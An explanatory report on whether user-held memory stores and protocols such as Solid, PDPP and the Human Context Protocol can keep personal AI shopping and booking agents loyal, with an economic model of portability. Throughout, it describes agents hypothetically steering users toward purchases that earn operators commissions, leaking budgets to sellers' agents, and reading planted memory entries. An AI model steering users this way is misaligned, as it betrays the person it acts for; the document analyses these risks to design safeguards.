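# Can user-held data keep personal AI agents loyal to their users?

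## What is a loyal agent, and who holds what it knows?

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person, such as by buying, booking, negotiating or writing, and uses stored information about that person to do so. Such agents are already common. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 400 million customers had used Amazon's shopping agent within a year. Many agents belong to companies that also sell advertising, collect commissions or run shops, and what makes the company money does not always suit the user.

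One proposed remedy is to move the stored information from the company to a personal data store, data trust or data cooperative, where the user decides who reads it. That would change who controls the data, but it would not necessarily keep the agent loyal to the user.

### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent receives a goal and works through the steps, whereas a chatbot answers one question at a time. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the think tank New America, gives the example of renewing a driver's licence. A chatbot can explain the process, while an agent would fill in the application, schedule the test and file for a fee waiver. To do this, the agent might need the person's calendar, medical records and bank statements. Inside the agent, a language model interprets text, an orchestrator (the planning software) selects the next step, and credentials let the agent log in to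 outside services, which engineers call tools.

The part that matters most here is the agent's memory, meaning the facts, preferences and inferences about a user that it keeps between sessions and reads before acting. Usually, software saves these as notes in a database, picks out the relevant ones when a new request arrives, and adds them to what the model receives. The model itself does not change. This design does not require the database to belong to the company that runs the agent.

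When Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, it gave the example of a customer who types in an error code from a dishwasher. The assistant already has the make on file, because the customer once asked about detergent pods on a kitchen speaker, and it explains the fault. New America describes a more sensitive case, in which an agent could infer that its user spends more impulsively when the calendar is overbooked. The user never typed that in and may not know the agent has it, and a seller would find it more useful than the make of the dishwasher.

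The provider is the company that trains the model. The operator offers the agent to users and writes its standing instructions. The counterparty is the shop, airline, bank or other agent on the other side of a transaction. One company can fill all three roles. Amazon's assistant uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom model, so Anthropic and Amazon are both providers. Amazon is also the operator, and it is the counterparty whenever a customer buys from Amazon.

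### What loyalty means

Suppose Ruth, who lives in Chicago, asks her agent for a flight to Lisbon that costs less than $800 and arrives by Friday evening, in time for a wedding on Saturday. Two tickets meet her requirements, one for $640 and one for $790. They are the same in every other respect she cares about, so she would choose the cheaper one if she saw both.

Loyalty means acting in the user's interest within the delegated task, even when this conflicts with the interests of the provider, the operator or the counterparty. A loyal agent books Ruth the cheaper ticket, at $640. It is still loyal if that airline pays the operator a commission, as long as the commission didn't affect the choice. An agent steers when it moves the user's choice towards what pays someone else. We can test for steering by keeping Ruth, her request and the fares fixed, changing who pays whom, and checking whether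 the agent books a different ticket. Researchers have run experiments of roughly this kind on sponsored recommendations.

Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, the American consumer organisation's account of a 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School, illustrates the same distinction with a man shopping for a dishwasher. A loyal agent compares machines on his criteria, while a disloyal one favours the manufacturers that pay the highest commission. Because he gets a working dishwasher either way, he would struggle to notice the disloyalty. Workshop participants suggested independent audits and simulated purchases to detect it.

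The idea of a loyal agent comes from law, where an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, under that person's control, in a relationship of trust that carries duties. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* notes that software cannot take on such duties alone, so it applies the idea to the AI agent together with the organisation that operates it. That seems right, because a disloyal AI agent is a product that a company designed and can change, whether or not the software intends anything.

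A loyal agent can still make mistakes. Ruth's agent might find the cheap fare but confuse the time zones and book a flight that lands after the ceremony. Nobody gains from that mistake, and a better model would probably avoid it. But a better model would not stop an agent from steering her for someone else's benefit, and could make the steering more skilful.

Loyalty also differs from obedience. Ruth asked for a fare under $800, and the $790 ticket met that request. An order can also work against the person who gives it. If she had demanded the cheapest ticket available and that flight landed on Sunday, an obedient agent would have bought it, while a loyal one would have pointed out the date first. The legal model allows for this because the person in charge sets the goal and the agent uses judgment about how to reach it. That discretion can also hide steering, and an agent without it would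 have little means to steer.

Loyalty is different from privacy, the quality most often mistaken for it. An agent could keep every fact about Ruth secret from the airlines and still use those facts to choose the ticket that earns its operator the most. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats the two separately in its advertising principles. It promises in one that advertisers will not see users' conversations, and in another that advertising will not influence answers.

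### How agents earn money

With a subscription, the user pays a flat fee and the operator earns nothing extra from any particular ticket. In January 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*, OpenAI's three consumer plans, Go, Plus and Pro, cost $8, $20 and $200 a month. A flat fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the operator still saves money if the agent checks fewer airlines or runs on a cheaper model. Some subscribers also still see ads, as they do on the $8 plan.

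OpenAI announced its advertising plan on 16 January in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported on 21 October that the ads had reached 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers. The ads still appear only on the two cheapest plans, Free and Go, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan and 25 more countries* (2026).

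In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier clicks. Users can turn the use of past chats and memory on or off in the settings. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model now interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction among advertisers. The winning ad is labeled and appears separately from the answer.

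OpenAI says that ads do not influence its assistant's answers. Its early evidence, from March 2026, was that measures of consumer trust had not changed and that users seldom dismissed the ads. This is weak support, because users who were steered without noticing would trust the assistant as much as before, but it is not evidence of steering either. The larger problem is that an ad label protects someone who reads an answer and then decides. When an agent books the flight itself, Ruth sees a receipt, which has no obvious place to separate advice from advertising.

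In September OpenAI also began testing what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation in ChatGPT with an agent that a business sponsors. This agent belongs to the counterparty, and a user who has just been talking to ChatGPT will have to remember that.

Commissions affect what an agent does more directly, because the money arrives only if the sale goes through. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay on Schneier on Security, raises the doubt of whether an agent booking a holiday recommended an airline because it suited the traveller or because the airline pays for each mention. The essay offers no proof that any assistant secretly takes such payments. It does report that many ChatGPT users believed they were seeing paid placements in answers even before the ads began, which is some evidence that users find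 it hard to rule them out.

Some operators sell the goods their assistants recommend. Amazon created Alexa for Shopping by merging Rufus, its shopping chatbot, with the Alexa+ voice assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon merges Rufus and Alexa into one shopping assistant* (2026) reports that, by Amazon's own estimate, Rufus had brought in nearly $12 billion of additional sales on an annualised basis in 2025. In October 2026, as Constantin reported, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts that American customers who use the new assistant spend 50% more per order than those who do not. These sales figures show that Amazon has a great deal to gain from how the assistant recommends products, but the 50% difference cannot show steering, because people may well turn to an assistant when they already have a large order in mind.

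Amazon also earns money from advertisers. Its advertising services, of which the assistant is only a part, took in $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) tells advertisers that their existing sponsored campaigns automatically qualify to appear in Alexa for Shopping conversations. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that Rufus named about five products where a page of search results used to list fifty. Each of those five places is therefore worth more to a seller, and the customer has fewer products to compare. Some features do favor the customer over the sale. For example, the assistant shows up to a year of price history, which must sometimes lead a customer not to buy.

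### Five things that shape what an agent does

Five things determine which ticket Ruth's agent buys: its memory, the model, the operator's instructions, the tools and counterparties it deals with, and who pays. Any of them could lead it to buy the $790 fare and lose Ruth $150.

Her agent's memory might wrongly say that she prefers the more expensive airline, because the software inferred this from a single trip that her employer booked. It might also contain the fact that she paid $1,100 for a similar flight last year, and the agent might treat this as a sign that she will not object to $790. The second case would be closer to disloyalty, even though the memory is accurate. In an ordinary commercial assistant, the operator decides what to save and when to use it, though users can view some of it. Amazon's customers can ask the assistant what it knows about them and update the details, and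 Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* points them to a page for reviewing and managing their conversations. This gives them some control over the data, but Amazon still keeps the records and uses them under its own privacy notice.

The provider controls the model. Training might have biased it towards famous brands, and the $790 airline is the famous one. Such a bias would be a flaw of competence if the model picked it up incidentally from its training text, but steering if the provider trained it in for money. Ruth could not tell from the ticket whether the bias was accidental or deliberate.

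The operator's instructions are text that the model receives before Ruth's request, and she normally never sees them. A single line would be enough to make the agent present partner airlines first. Of the five, this is probably the easiest for an operator to change, because it requires no training and no new data.

The operator chooses which tools to connect but otherwise has little control over tools or counterparties. The search tool might not cover the airline with the $640 fare, or an airline might use what the agent tells it to charge Ruth more. New America describes a form of commerce in which a user's agent sends the seller details such as loyalty memberships and a budget, and the seller's agent replies with an offer. An airline that receives "under $800" has a strong incentive to offer $790. The agent has then given away Ruth's bargaining position, even though no one on her side meant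 her harm.

Who pays differs from the other four because it affects the choice of ticket only through them. If the more expensive airline pays the operator $40 for each booking, the operator has a reason to write the line about partner airlines, to connect the search tool that leaves out the rival, or to treat Ruth's past spending as permission. The operator and its business partners set these payment terms, while Ruth usually only chooses a plan.

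### Moving the memory to the user

A personal data store keeps one person's data separate from the applications that use it, and the person grants and withdraws access. Ruth could keep her past trips and seating preferences in her store and let a booking agent read only those, for this one journey. Permission limited in this way is called scoped access.

In a data trust, trustees manage data, or the legal rights over it, under a duty to the beneficiaries. The trustees would decide which booking services may use Ruth's travel records and on what terms, so she would not have to judge each request.

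A data cooperative is an organisation that its members own and govern, and where they pool their data or their rights. For example, several thousand travellers who pooled their receipts could see what others had paid for the Lisbon flight, which no single member's records would show.

All of these arrangements move the first of the five things, the memory, out of the operator's hands. The strong claim is that this keeps the agent loyal. That is a lot to expect from one change, since the model, the instructions, the tools and the payments can all stay exactly as they were. Consumer Reports' own outline of a loyal system lists data stewardship as only one of five levels that need guarantees. The others are governance, instructions and tools, communication between agents, and identity and payments. A more modest claim is that if Ruth can take her memory to a rival service, her present operator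 risks losing her business by steering her.

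## How does a user-held memory store work?

Suppose Ruth has moved her agent's memory of her into her own store and again asks the agent for the flight to Lisbon. Her past trips are no longer in the operator's database, so the agent has to request them, and the store can refuse. The designs and experiments on such stores concern control of the data, meaning which facts about Ruth reach the agent and what she can do about them afterwards. None of them measured whether an agent then buys the $640 ticket or the $790 one.

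### One request, step by step

Stanford's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) divides a user-held memory into five components. The memory store keeps the entries, each with a date, a source and a level of confidence. A policy and authorization service checks who may see them, and a context router selects the ones a task needs. An audit log records each access and change. Outside agents use an interface to search, add, update or delete entries within their permissions. The report came out of a March workshop that Stanford's institute for human-centered AI organised with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon Web Services.

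Ruth's agent first has to identify itself. Under *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* (2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the agent logs in with an identity provider, requests an access token from an authorization server, and sends the token to the storage with its request. The login establishes whose software is making the request, but a disloyal agent can also pass it.

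The agent then asks for particular data. One draft standard for such requests is the Personal Data Portability Protocol (PDPP), which the Vana Foundation began and now develops in the open. LF Decentralized Trust's *Introducing PDP-Connect* explains that PDPP covers how a person permits an application to read personal data and leaves storage to other designs. Under PDPP's *Protocol Spec* (2026), a request states the type of record, the fields and dates it covers, the purpose, and whether access is one-time or continuous. If Ruth agrees, the server issues a grant, a fixed record of what she allowed.

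She could let the agent see the airline, seat and departure time of every trip since January 2024, but not the fares. The $1,100 she paid last year stays in the store, so the agent cannot take it as a sign that she will accept $790. Controlling the data removes one way of steering her but leaves others, because the agent still needs her $800 limit to search for a ticket.

When the request arrives, the policy service compares the token with the grant. It refuses the request if the grant has expired, if Ruth has revoked it, or if it doesn't cover the requested data. Ordinary software can check this with fixed rules, so the result doesn't have to depend on a language model's judgment.

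The context router works inside that limit. If the grant covers forty trips, the router might send only that Ruth likes an aisle seat on overnight flights and avoids connections of under an hour. Choosing the relevant facts usually requires a language model. The Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), which drew on 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgments, found that models selected two to three times too many personal facts as relevant. Ruth should therefore rely on the grant, rather than the router, to keep a fact back.

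The router can also leak data itself. Stanford HAI notes that most current memory systems use a model on an outside company's servers to filter and summarise entries. That company therefore receives the entries before the router has cut them down. Running the router on Ruth's own machine would avoid this, if a small enough model can do the work.

The entries the router selects go into the model's prompt as readable text, and the log records which agent read which entries and when. After the booking, the agent may write something back, such as "chose the cheaper of two similar fares". The workshop's design stores this as a candidate memory with its source, then merges duplicates and resolves conflicts. It also separates facts Ruth stated from inferences a model drew. Her supposed preference for the expensive airline would appear as an inference from a single trip, and she could delete it.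 Letting agents write to the store is risky, because a false or planted entry will mislead every agent that reads it later. These steps also don't prevent the operator from keeping its own notes on the booking.

### Solid

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, also invented Solid, a set of specifications for personal online data stores, or pods. Under the Solid Project's *Solid Protocol*, each item in a pod has its own web address, and containers group items much as folders do. A web address called a WebID identifies a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Every pod has at least one owner, who controls everything in it.

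Each item can have a separate file of access rules. Schneier on Security's *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* gives the examples "Alice can read this document" and "Bob can write to this folder". (The essay is an advocate's account and first appeared on the blog of Inrupt, a company that Berners-Lee co-founded.) Solid has separate permissions for reading, writing and appending. Append permission suits an agent's memory because the agent can add a note about the Lisbon trip without being able to erase an older one.

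Solid separates three things that most online services bundle. *Solid* (2024), a set of slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes them as an identity for login, an application that supplies the features, and a pod that holds the data. Ruth could replace her booking application and keep her trip data, because the new one would read the same pod in the same standard format. She could rent space for the pod from a hosting company, but she would then rely on that company to apply her rules.

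Access rules in the pod attach to whole items, so how finely she can share depends on how she, or her software, has arranged the data. If one file holds both her seats and her fares, an agent with permission to read the seats can read the fares too. PDPP allows finer sharing, because its server can return some fields of a record and withhold the rest.

An agent can learn something about a file even if it isn't allowed to open it. Under the W3C draft, an agent that may read a container receives a list of the items it can open, and the server may also list items it can't. If a file's address contained the word "oncology", the agent could guess the subject from the address alone. PDPP prevents a similar leak when an agent updates its copy of Ruth's records. The agent learns of a change only if it affects a field she shared, so it can't tell when a hidden field has changed.

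The Solid Protocol is still a draft and is not on the W3C's standards track, but the Linked Web Storage draft, which the W3C last updated on 23 November 2026, is. W3C's *Linked Web Storage Working Group Charter* lists Solid's identity and access-control specifications as possible inputs.

Solid's designers built it for applications that a person opens and uses. *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, by Spadea, Carta and colleagues, adapts Solid to agents that act by themselves. Each agent gets its own WebID and cryptographic keys, so Ruth could revoke a shopping agent's access without affecting a health agent's. Requests go through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The server checks the pod's rules, translates the request into a database query and returns only the matching facts. Access is denied by default, and the user's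 policy overrides an institution's when the two conflict.

Spadea and colleagues propose that an outside agent dealing with a user's agent learn only the outcome. A scheduling agent could book an evening off for someone close to burnout without revealing why. Their published tests cover a different part of the project, which trains models across many people's data without collecting it in one place. One such model predicted financial distress almost as well as a model trained on pooled data. The team ran those tests before fully connecting the system to Solid, so nobody has yet measured how well the access rules work when an outside agent requests data.

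### The Human Context Protocol

Solid can hold any kind of file. The Human Context Protocol (HCP) covers only a person's preferences, which the person writes in ordinary language. Shah, South and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, contrast this with the usual practice, in which a company infers people's preferences from their clicks. Ruth might write that she will accept a connection to save $100, but not if it means landing after nine in the evening. Her clicks would probably not reveal this rule, and a language model can apply it without a special format.

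An earlier version of the paper, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, lists three design principles: preferences in natural language, scoped sharing, and strong authentication with revocation. The work went to the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as a position paper and comes with a working prototype.

The HCP server sits between the model and whatever software stores the memories. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which is building a reference version with Consumer Reports, describes three tools the server gives the model. One shows how the preferences are organised, another searches them, and the third updates them. The server does not depend on how the assistant or the storage works internally, so Ruth could in principle change either one and keep her preferences.

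Plain language makes preferences easy to write but harder to separate by topic. "I need an aisle seat because of my knee operation" contains both a travel preference and a medical fact. A policy service can check whether an entry has the label "travel", but someone has to assign that label and notice that the medical fact should be withheld. In practice, a language model will often do this, with the tendency to overshare that the Language Interaction Lab measured.

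Shah and colleagues describe HCP as giving people "granular, revocable control over how their data steers AI systems". The mechanism only lets them control which data reach the system. Ruth can decide whether an agent sees her rule about connections, but the model and the operator's instructions determine whether the agent follows the rule or uses it to work out how much discomfort she will put up with.

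### Charlie

Inrupt is developing a personal agent named Charlie that would do more than a pod or a preference server. According to Inrupt's *Meet Charlie*, the agent would gather the user's important information in a vault. For each task, it would select the relevant information and recommend which company's AI model should do the work. It would also replace personal details with similar but false ones before anything reaches that model.

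Unlike the other designs, Charlie can choose between models. If one provider's model began to favour famous airlines, Charlie could send Ruth's next question to another provider. Spreading her tasks over several providers would also give each one less of her history. But whoever runs Charlie would control that choice and could have their own interests. Inrupt plans to release the technology through companies and governments, so Ruth's version might come from her bank. If the bank had a stake in one AI provider, it would have a reason to prefer that provider's model.

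Inrupt calls Charlie "entirely on your side". It has not yet released the agent to the public, and its description includes no test results or explanation of how Charlie picks a model. Other systems provide at least some evidence about disguising personal details.

### What it costs to tell an agent less

A store that withholds facts is of little use to Ruth if the agent then serves her badly. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a travel planner. The system records a person's web browsing and offers it to outside agents at three levels of detail. The most revealing level is the browsing history itself, with page addresses, titles and summaries. The middle level is a set of keywords, which can still include the name of a town or an illness. The least revealing level is a selection of interests from a fixed list.

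Eight people in Japan played 20 fictional characters and browsed the web in character. The planner then proposed destinations using each level of detail. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both ran the planner and graded its plans from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the character's preferences, how novel they were and how sound the reasons were. Plans based on the full history averaged 4.32, compared with 4.20 for the longest list of interests, which had 810 categories, and 3.73 for a list of only 26 broad categories.

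The 97.2% figure somewhat overstates how well the categories did, because a planner with no data scored 2.28 and one with only a basic profile scored 3.30. The categories captured 88% of the gain that browsing data brought over the profile, which is still a good result for disclosing less. However, the planner received the profile in every condition except the one with no data, so even at the most private level it had the person's name, age, date of birth, gender and address.

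The scores are also somewhat uncertain because a model assigned them. Its grades correlated only moderately with the average of eight human raters (0.45 to 0.53). The Language Interaction Lab found a larger gap in its own study, where model judges rated personalised answers highly but people thought them no better than generic ones. If the same is true of travel plans, personal data improve them less than the scores suggest, and Ruth would lose even less by withholding hers.

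Maeda and colleagues designed an authorization system but did not build it for this study. They used a cloud model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, to sort the browsing histories into categories because the histories were too long for many models that run on a user's own device. As a result, OpenAI received the detailed histories, although the travel planner did not.

Disguising details, as Charlie is meant to do, has to cover what a person types as well as stored memories. *PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal et al., 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old in Mountain View who was recently diagnosed with depression and wants a therapist nearby. Removing the age and town leaves the diagnosis in the prompt, and even if the word "depression" is removed too, a provider can guess the diagnosis from the request for a therapist.

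PromptPET is a program on the user's side that alters a prompt before the provider sees it. The researchers tested it on 2,182 opening messages from real chatbot users, each with some sensitive content. GPT-4.1 played a provider that answers properly but also builds an advertising profile. The researchers scored privacy and usefulness from 0 to 1. The privacy score rises as the profile differs more from the one the original message would have produced, and the usefulness score measures how close the answer is to the one the original message would have received.

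| Disguise | What happens to the sensitive phrase | Privacy | Usefulness | Messages scoring well on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | It stays | 0.21 | 0.90 | 21.1% |
| Redact | A blank takes its place | 0.59 | 0.63 | 39.4% |
| Replace | "Mountain View" becomes "Palo Alto" | 0.62 | 0.67 | 41.9% |
| Abstract | "Depression" becomes "health" | 0.70 | 0.65 | 51.2% |
| Add decoys | It stays, next to a false one | 0.77 | 0.76 | 73.7% |
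| PromptPET | The program picks one of the four for each phrase | 0.78 | 0.75 | 73.8% |

Decoys did best, while blanking out words, the most obvious precaution, did worst on both measures. With a decoy, the request for a therapist goes out unchanged alongside an invented request for a dentist, and the program deletes the part about the dentist from the reply. At full strength, letting PromptPET choose among disguises worked almost no better than using decoys alone, and it chose decoys for 84.8% of phrases.

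The provider still receives the real request along with the decoys, however. The privacy score improves because the scoring averages the real interest with the false one. An advertiser could show the user ads for both a therapist and a dentist. Yang and colleagues also do not address a provider that compares many messages from the same account. The program picks decoys at random, but a user with a real illness keeps mentioning it, so such a provider could probably tell the two apart over time.

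In 17.5% of messages, the surrounding text still revealed the profile even though PromptPET had altered about three phrases in each. Disguising the messages also raised the median wait for an answer from 4.7 seconds to 17.1.

Puda's planner and the chatbot in the PromptPET tests only gave advice, and an agent that makes purchases can't disguise as much about its user. Ruth could use vague or false details while her agent researches Lisbon, but the booking requires true ones, because the airline needs her real name and a decoy destination might lead the agent to buy a second ticket. These experiments also don't show whether a planner that knows less about its users steers them less, since an operator that wants to sell the $790 ticket can list it first for everybody.

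### What a store can enforce

The workshop report calls two conditions non-negotiable: outside applications must never get unlimited access, and the system's trustworthiness must rest on operations that it can enforce and audit, not on recipients choosing to comply. A store can meet the first condition, but it can meet the second only until the data leave the store.

PDPP's designers are unusually candid about this. They separate the terms that a server enforces from declarations, such as the purpose of a request, and from free-text assurances by the company that wants the data. The consent screen has to keep these visibly apart and attribute the assurances to the company. Applied to Ruth's booking, the division looks like this:

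| What Ruth wants | What makes it happen |
|---|---|
| The agent sees her trips but not her medical notes | The server returns only the records in the grant |
| It sees seats but not fares | The server removes the other fields |
| It reads nothing after Friday | The grant expires, and the server rejects later requests |
| It deletes its copy within 90 days | The recipient's promise, which the grant records |
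| It uses the trips only for this booking | The recipient's promise, which the grant records |
| It does not pass them to the airline | A promise, if someone has put it in the terms |
| It does not work out how much she would pay | A promise, if someone has put it in the terms |

PDPP has one special rule about purpose, which requires the server to get Ruth's explicit consent before it issues a grant for AI training. But the rule depends on the purpose the recipient declares, so a company that declared "personalization" and then trained a model on her trips would never trigger it.

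Revoking a grant is meant to block further access, but it does not delete what the agent has already read. When Ruth revokes a grant, the server rejects the agent's next request, provided it checks whether the grant is still active. Some access tokens carry their own proof of validity, and a server that relied on this proof alone might keep accepting them until they expired. PDPP therefore forbids servers to rely on such tokens alone for revocation. The recipient's retention promise and the law govern any copies the agent has already made, because the protocol does not control the recipient's systems.

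If Ruth deletes a record that can change, such as a profile or a list of preferences, the server sends a deletion notice to agents that keep a synchronised copy, but it can't make them act on the notice. An agent whose access she has already revoked won't receive one, because it can no longer query the server.

Agents can also pass copies of the data to other services. If the booking agent has sent her trips to a hotel service, revoking the agent's grant does not affect the hotel's copy. Stanford HAI leaves open how a withdrawal of consent should spread through connected services. Spadea and colleagues describe withdrawal as taking effect immediately, but this is true only of further reading from the pod.

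A store has even less control over what a model infers. A model might guess Ruth's employer, religion and approximate income from just the dates and destinations of her trips. She never shared those facts, so she has no entry to delete and no grant to revoke. The most a store can do is let her share fewer trips, which makes the guesses less accurate.

The store also cannot check what the model does with the data. Suppose the agent reads Ruth's seating preferences at 2:02 p.m. The store's access log will be the same whether the agent then buys the $640 ticket or buys the $790 ticket for a $40 commission. An audit of the log can catch an agent that reads too much, but not one that reads only what it should and then acts in someone else's interest.

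The remaining promises depend on contract, and a recent standard for machine-readable privacy terms, known as MyTerms, could help Ruth with these. The engineering association IEEE published it in January 2026, according to ProjectVRM, a group that promotes it. With MyTerms, the person proposes the terms and the company accepts them, the reverse of the usual arrangement. ProjectVRM's *Protocols for MyTerms* (2025) suggests that an HCP server could withhold Ruth's data until the recipient accepts her terms, and could keep a reference to them for later audit. Ruth would then have proof of what the company had agreed to, but she would still have to discover any breach herself, because her own log records nothing that happens after the company reads her data.

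## Does portable memory give providers a reason to stay loyal?

A user-held data store can't stop an operator from steering Ruth, but it might make steering her unprofitable. Suppose she finds out that her agent bought the $790 ticket to earn a commission. If a rival service can read her memory, she can switch that evening and lose very little. An operator that expects this has a financial reason to book the $640 ticket in the first place, even if no one inspects what the agent does.

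The operator usually has that reason, because it collects the commission. A provider has it too when it sells its own assistant, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### The exit argument

An agent's memory builds up with use. After a year, Ruth's agent has stored details about her knee, her aisle seat and the airports she avoids, and a new agent would have none of this information. Project Liberty's *Your data is AI's memory* (2026), a newsletter from an organisation that campaigns for user-held data, argues that "the very memory that improves performance raises the cost of leaving." It compares this with social networks, where people who closed their accounts lost their contacts and everything they had posted. The news site Android Authority reports that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep its memory and their old conversations. Neither source gives a figure for how many people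 stay for this reason.

Someone who would lose a lot by leaving will put up with some bad treatment, so an operator can steer her at little risk. Portable memory lowers the cost of leaving. More of the users who notice steering should then go, and each departure costs the operator whatever it would have earned from that user later. Steering pays when

gain per user > (chance the user notices) × (chance a user who notices leaves) × (value of keeping the user)

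Suppose, for illustration, that steering earns the operator $5 per user, keeping a user is worth $100, and 10% of users who notice the steering leave without portable memory, compared with 50% with it. If 22% of users notice, the operator's expected loss without portability is 0.22 × 0.10 × $100, or $2.20 per user.

| Share of users who notice | Expected loss if 10% of them leave | Expected loss if 50% of them leave | Does steering for $5 still pay with portability? |
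|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | $2.20 | $11.00 | No |
| 5% | $0.50 | $2.50 | Yes |

With portable memory, steering would stop being profitable for the operator once one in ten users noticed it, rather than half. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't help when steering is hard to notice. If only 5% of users noticed, the operator would lose an average of $5 per user even if all of those who noticed left, which is no more than it gained by steering. Portability doesn't make users more likely to notice, and experiments would have to measure how often they do.

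The result also depends on how much the operator gains. If the more expensive airline pays the operator $40 for Ruth's booking, 22% of users notice, and half of those leave, the commission is worth taking unless keeping Ruth is worth more than about $364.

Portability could also reduce what a user is worth to her operator. If Ruth can leave easily over a bad ticket, she can leave just as easily over a price rise or a rival's new feature, so her operator can count on less future income from her. The threat of losing her only works if the operator expects to profit from keeping her. If the value of keeping her fell from $100 to $40, the expected loss in the 22% case would be $4.40, and steering her to earn $5 would be profitable again. How far the value would fall is unknown.

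The user also needs a better provider to switch to. If every rival takes the same commissions, a user who notices that her agent is steering her has little reason to move, however portable her memory is. The argument therefore holds only if at least one competitor earns its money differently, perhaps through a flat subscription, and users can recognise it as more loyal.

Some people doubt that users would leave at all. *The Private Agent Memory Fallacy*, an essay from Zep, a company that builds memory software for agents, cites Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of 87 million users' data. Despite a public campaign to delete the app, Facebook's American mobile audience was 7% larger in April 2018 than a year earlier. But new users could have replaced angry users who left, so the total doesn't show how many did. The episode also fits the exit argument fairly well,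 because Facebook's users couldn't take their friends with them, and people mostly stay when leaving is hard.

### Would a company make leaving easy?

*Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) concludes that a platform that profits from captive users has little reason to let them leave. Its mathematical model includes one person, a platform that keeps the person's memory, and many outside businesses that pay to use that memory. The model covers who controls the data and who earns from it, but it does not include an agent that could make the wrong purchase on the person's behalf.

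In the model, memory loses a fixed fraction of its quality each period as it goes stale, and gains whatever the user and the platform add. Ruth adds to it when she corrects a mistake or mentions that she has changed jobs, and the platform adds to it by improving the software that extracts and organises what she has told it. Next period's quality is (1 − δ)*Q* + *Y*, where *Q* is the present quality, δ is the fraction lost and *Y* is the joint contribution.

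Theorem 1 shows that any division of rewards between Ruth and the platform leaves at least one of them with too little reason to maintain the memory. Suppose that one more unit of quality is worth $100 to everyone together. Ruth would put in the ideal amount of effort only if she received the full $100, and the same is true of the platform. But they have at most $100 to divide, and less if the buyers keep some of the benefit. Economists have long known that this problem occurs in teams whose members share what they produce.

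If the platform owns the memory outright, Ruth bears the risks of exposure and earns nothing, so in the model's simplest version she does no maintenance. If she owns it outright and takes all the income, the platform does none. Chen and colleagues generally favour giving both sides a continuing share, with more going to the one whose effort improves the memory more. They also separate the right to decide who uses the memory from the right to income from it, because changing one is no substitute for changing the other.

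Under Theorem 2, letting more buyers use the memory can reduce the long-run stock of good memory. Copying it costs nothing, but every use exposes Ruth a little more, and she may respond by telling the platform less. Suppose she receives no payment, her effort and the platform's are equally productive, and each use harms her by a fifth of what the keenest buyer would pay. If she still gets enough from her own use to keep maintaining the memory, the long-run stock rises as access widens to 40% of potential buyers, then falls as access widens further.

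Chen and colleagues list portability among the policies that widen access, but moving data does not necessarily give more companies access to it. If Ruth moves her memory from one booking agent to another and the first deletes its copy, no more companies are using it than before. The theorem would count against portability if the old operator kept its copy and continued to license it.

Chen and colleagues also find that the platform in their model doesn't provide portability, because it brings in no revenue and gives the user a better alternative. They conclude that portability and awareness matter more than legal ownership. A law that declared Ruth the owner of her memory would change little if she couldn't take it anywhere or didn't know how the platform used it. Portability corresponds to the chance of leaving in the inequality above. Awareness is related to the chance of noticing, but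 in the model it means awareness of exposure to buyers, which a user could have without ever noticing a steered purchase.

These results rest on strong assumptions:

- Records of where a memory came from are perfect, and both sides know how buyers will use it.
- Nobody can write a contract for each piece of effort.
- Harm to the user grows with the accuracy of the memory, and money can express it.
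- The parties can commit to terms before either does any work.

Chen and colleagues tested the model in a simulated economy where they knew the true answers. Across 36 settings, the formula behind Theorem 2 correctly predicted whether wider access would raise or lower the stock at 86.4% of the points they checked, but in the worst case it was right only 51% of the time, which is about chance. This shows that the mechanism can hold under a different pattern of demand, but not that real people maintain their memories less when more companies use them.

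They also say their conclusions would not hold if users contributed almost nothing to keeping their memories accurate, because it would then be more efficient for the platform to own the memories. It seems possible that users would contribute that little to an assistant that infers nearly everything from what they do. The model has only one platform, so they leave open whether competing platforms would offer the portability that a monopolist withholds.

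### What moves from one assistant to another

Competition has already produced some portable memory. On 26 March 2026, Google introduced tools for importing memories and old conversations into its Gemini assistant (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). A user copies a prompt from Gemini and pastes it into her present assistant, which writes out what it remembers about her. She then pastes the result into Gemini. Anthropic has a similar tool for its assistant, Claude, and promises in *Switch to Claude without starting over* that the first conversation will feel like the hundredth.

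The method needs no agreement between the companies, because the old assistant is answering a request from its own user. 9to5Mac, which printed one of these prompts, notes that people could use it to switch from any assistant with a memory to any other. With the prompt, the user asks for her standing instructions, personal details, projects, tools, and any corrections she has made, in her own words where possible.

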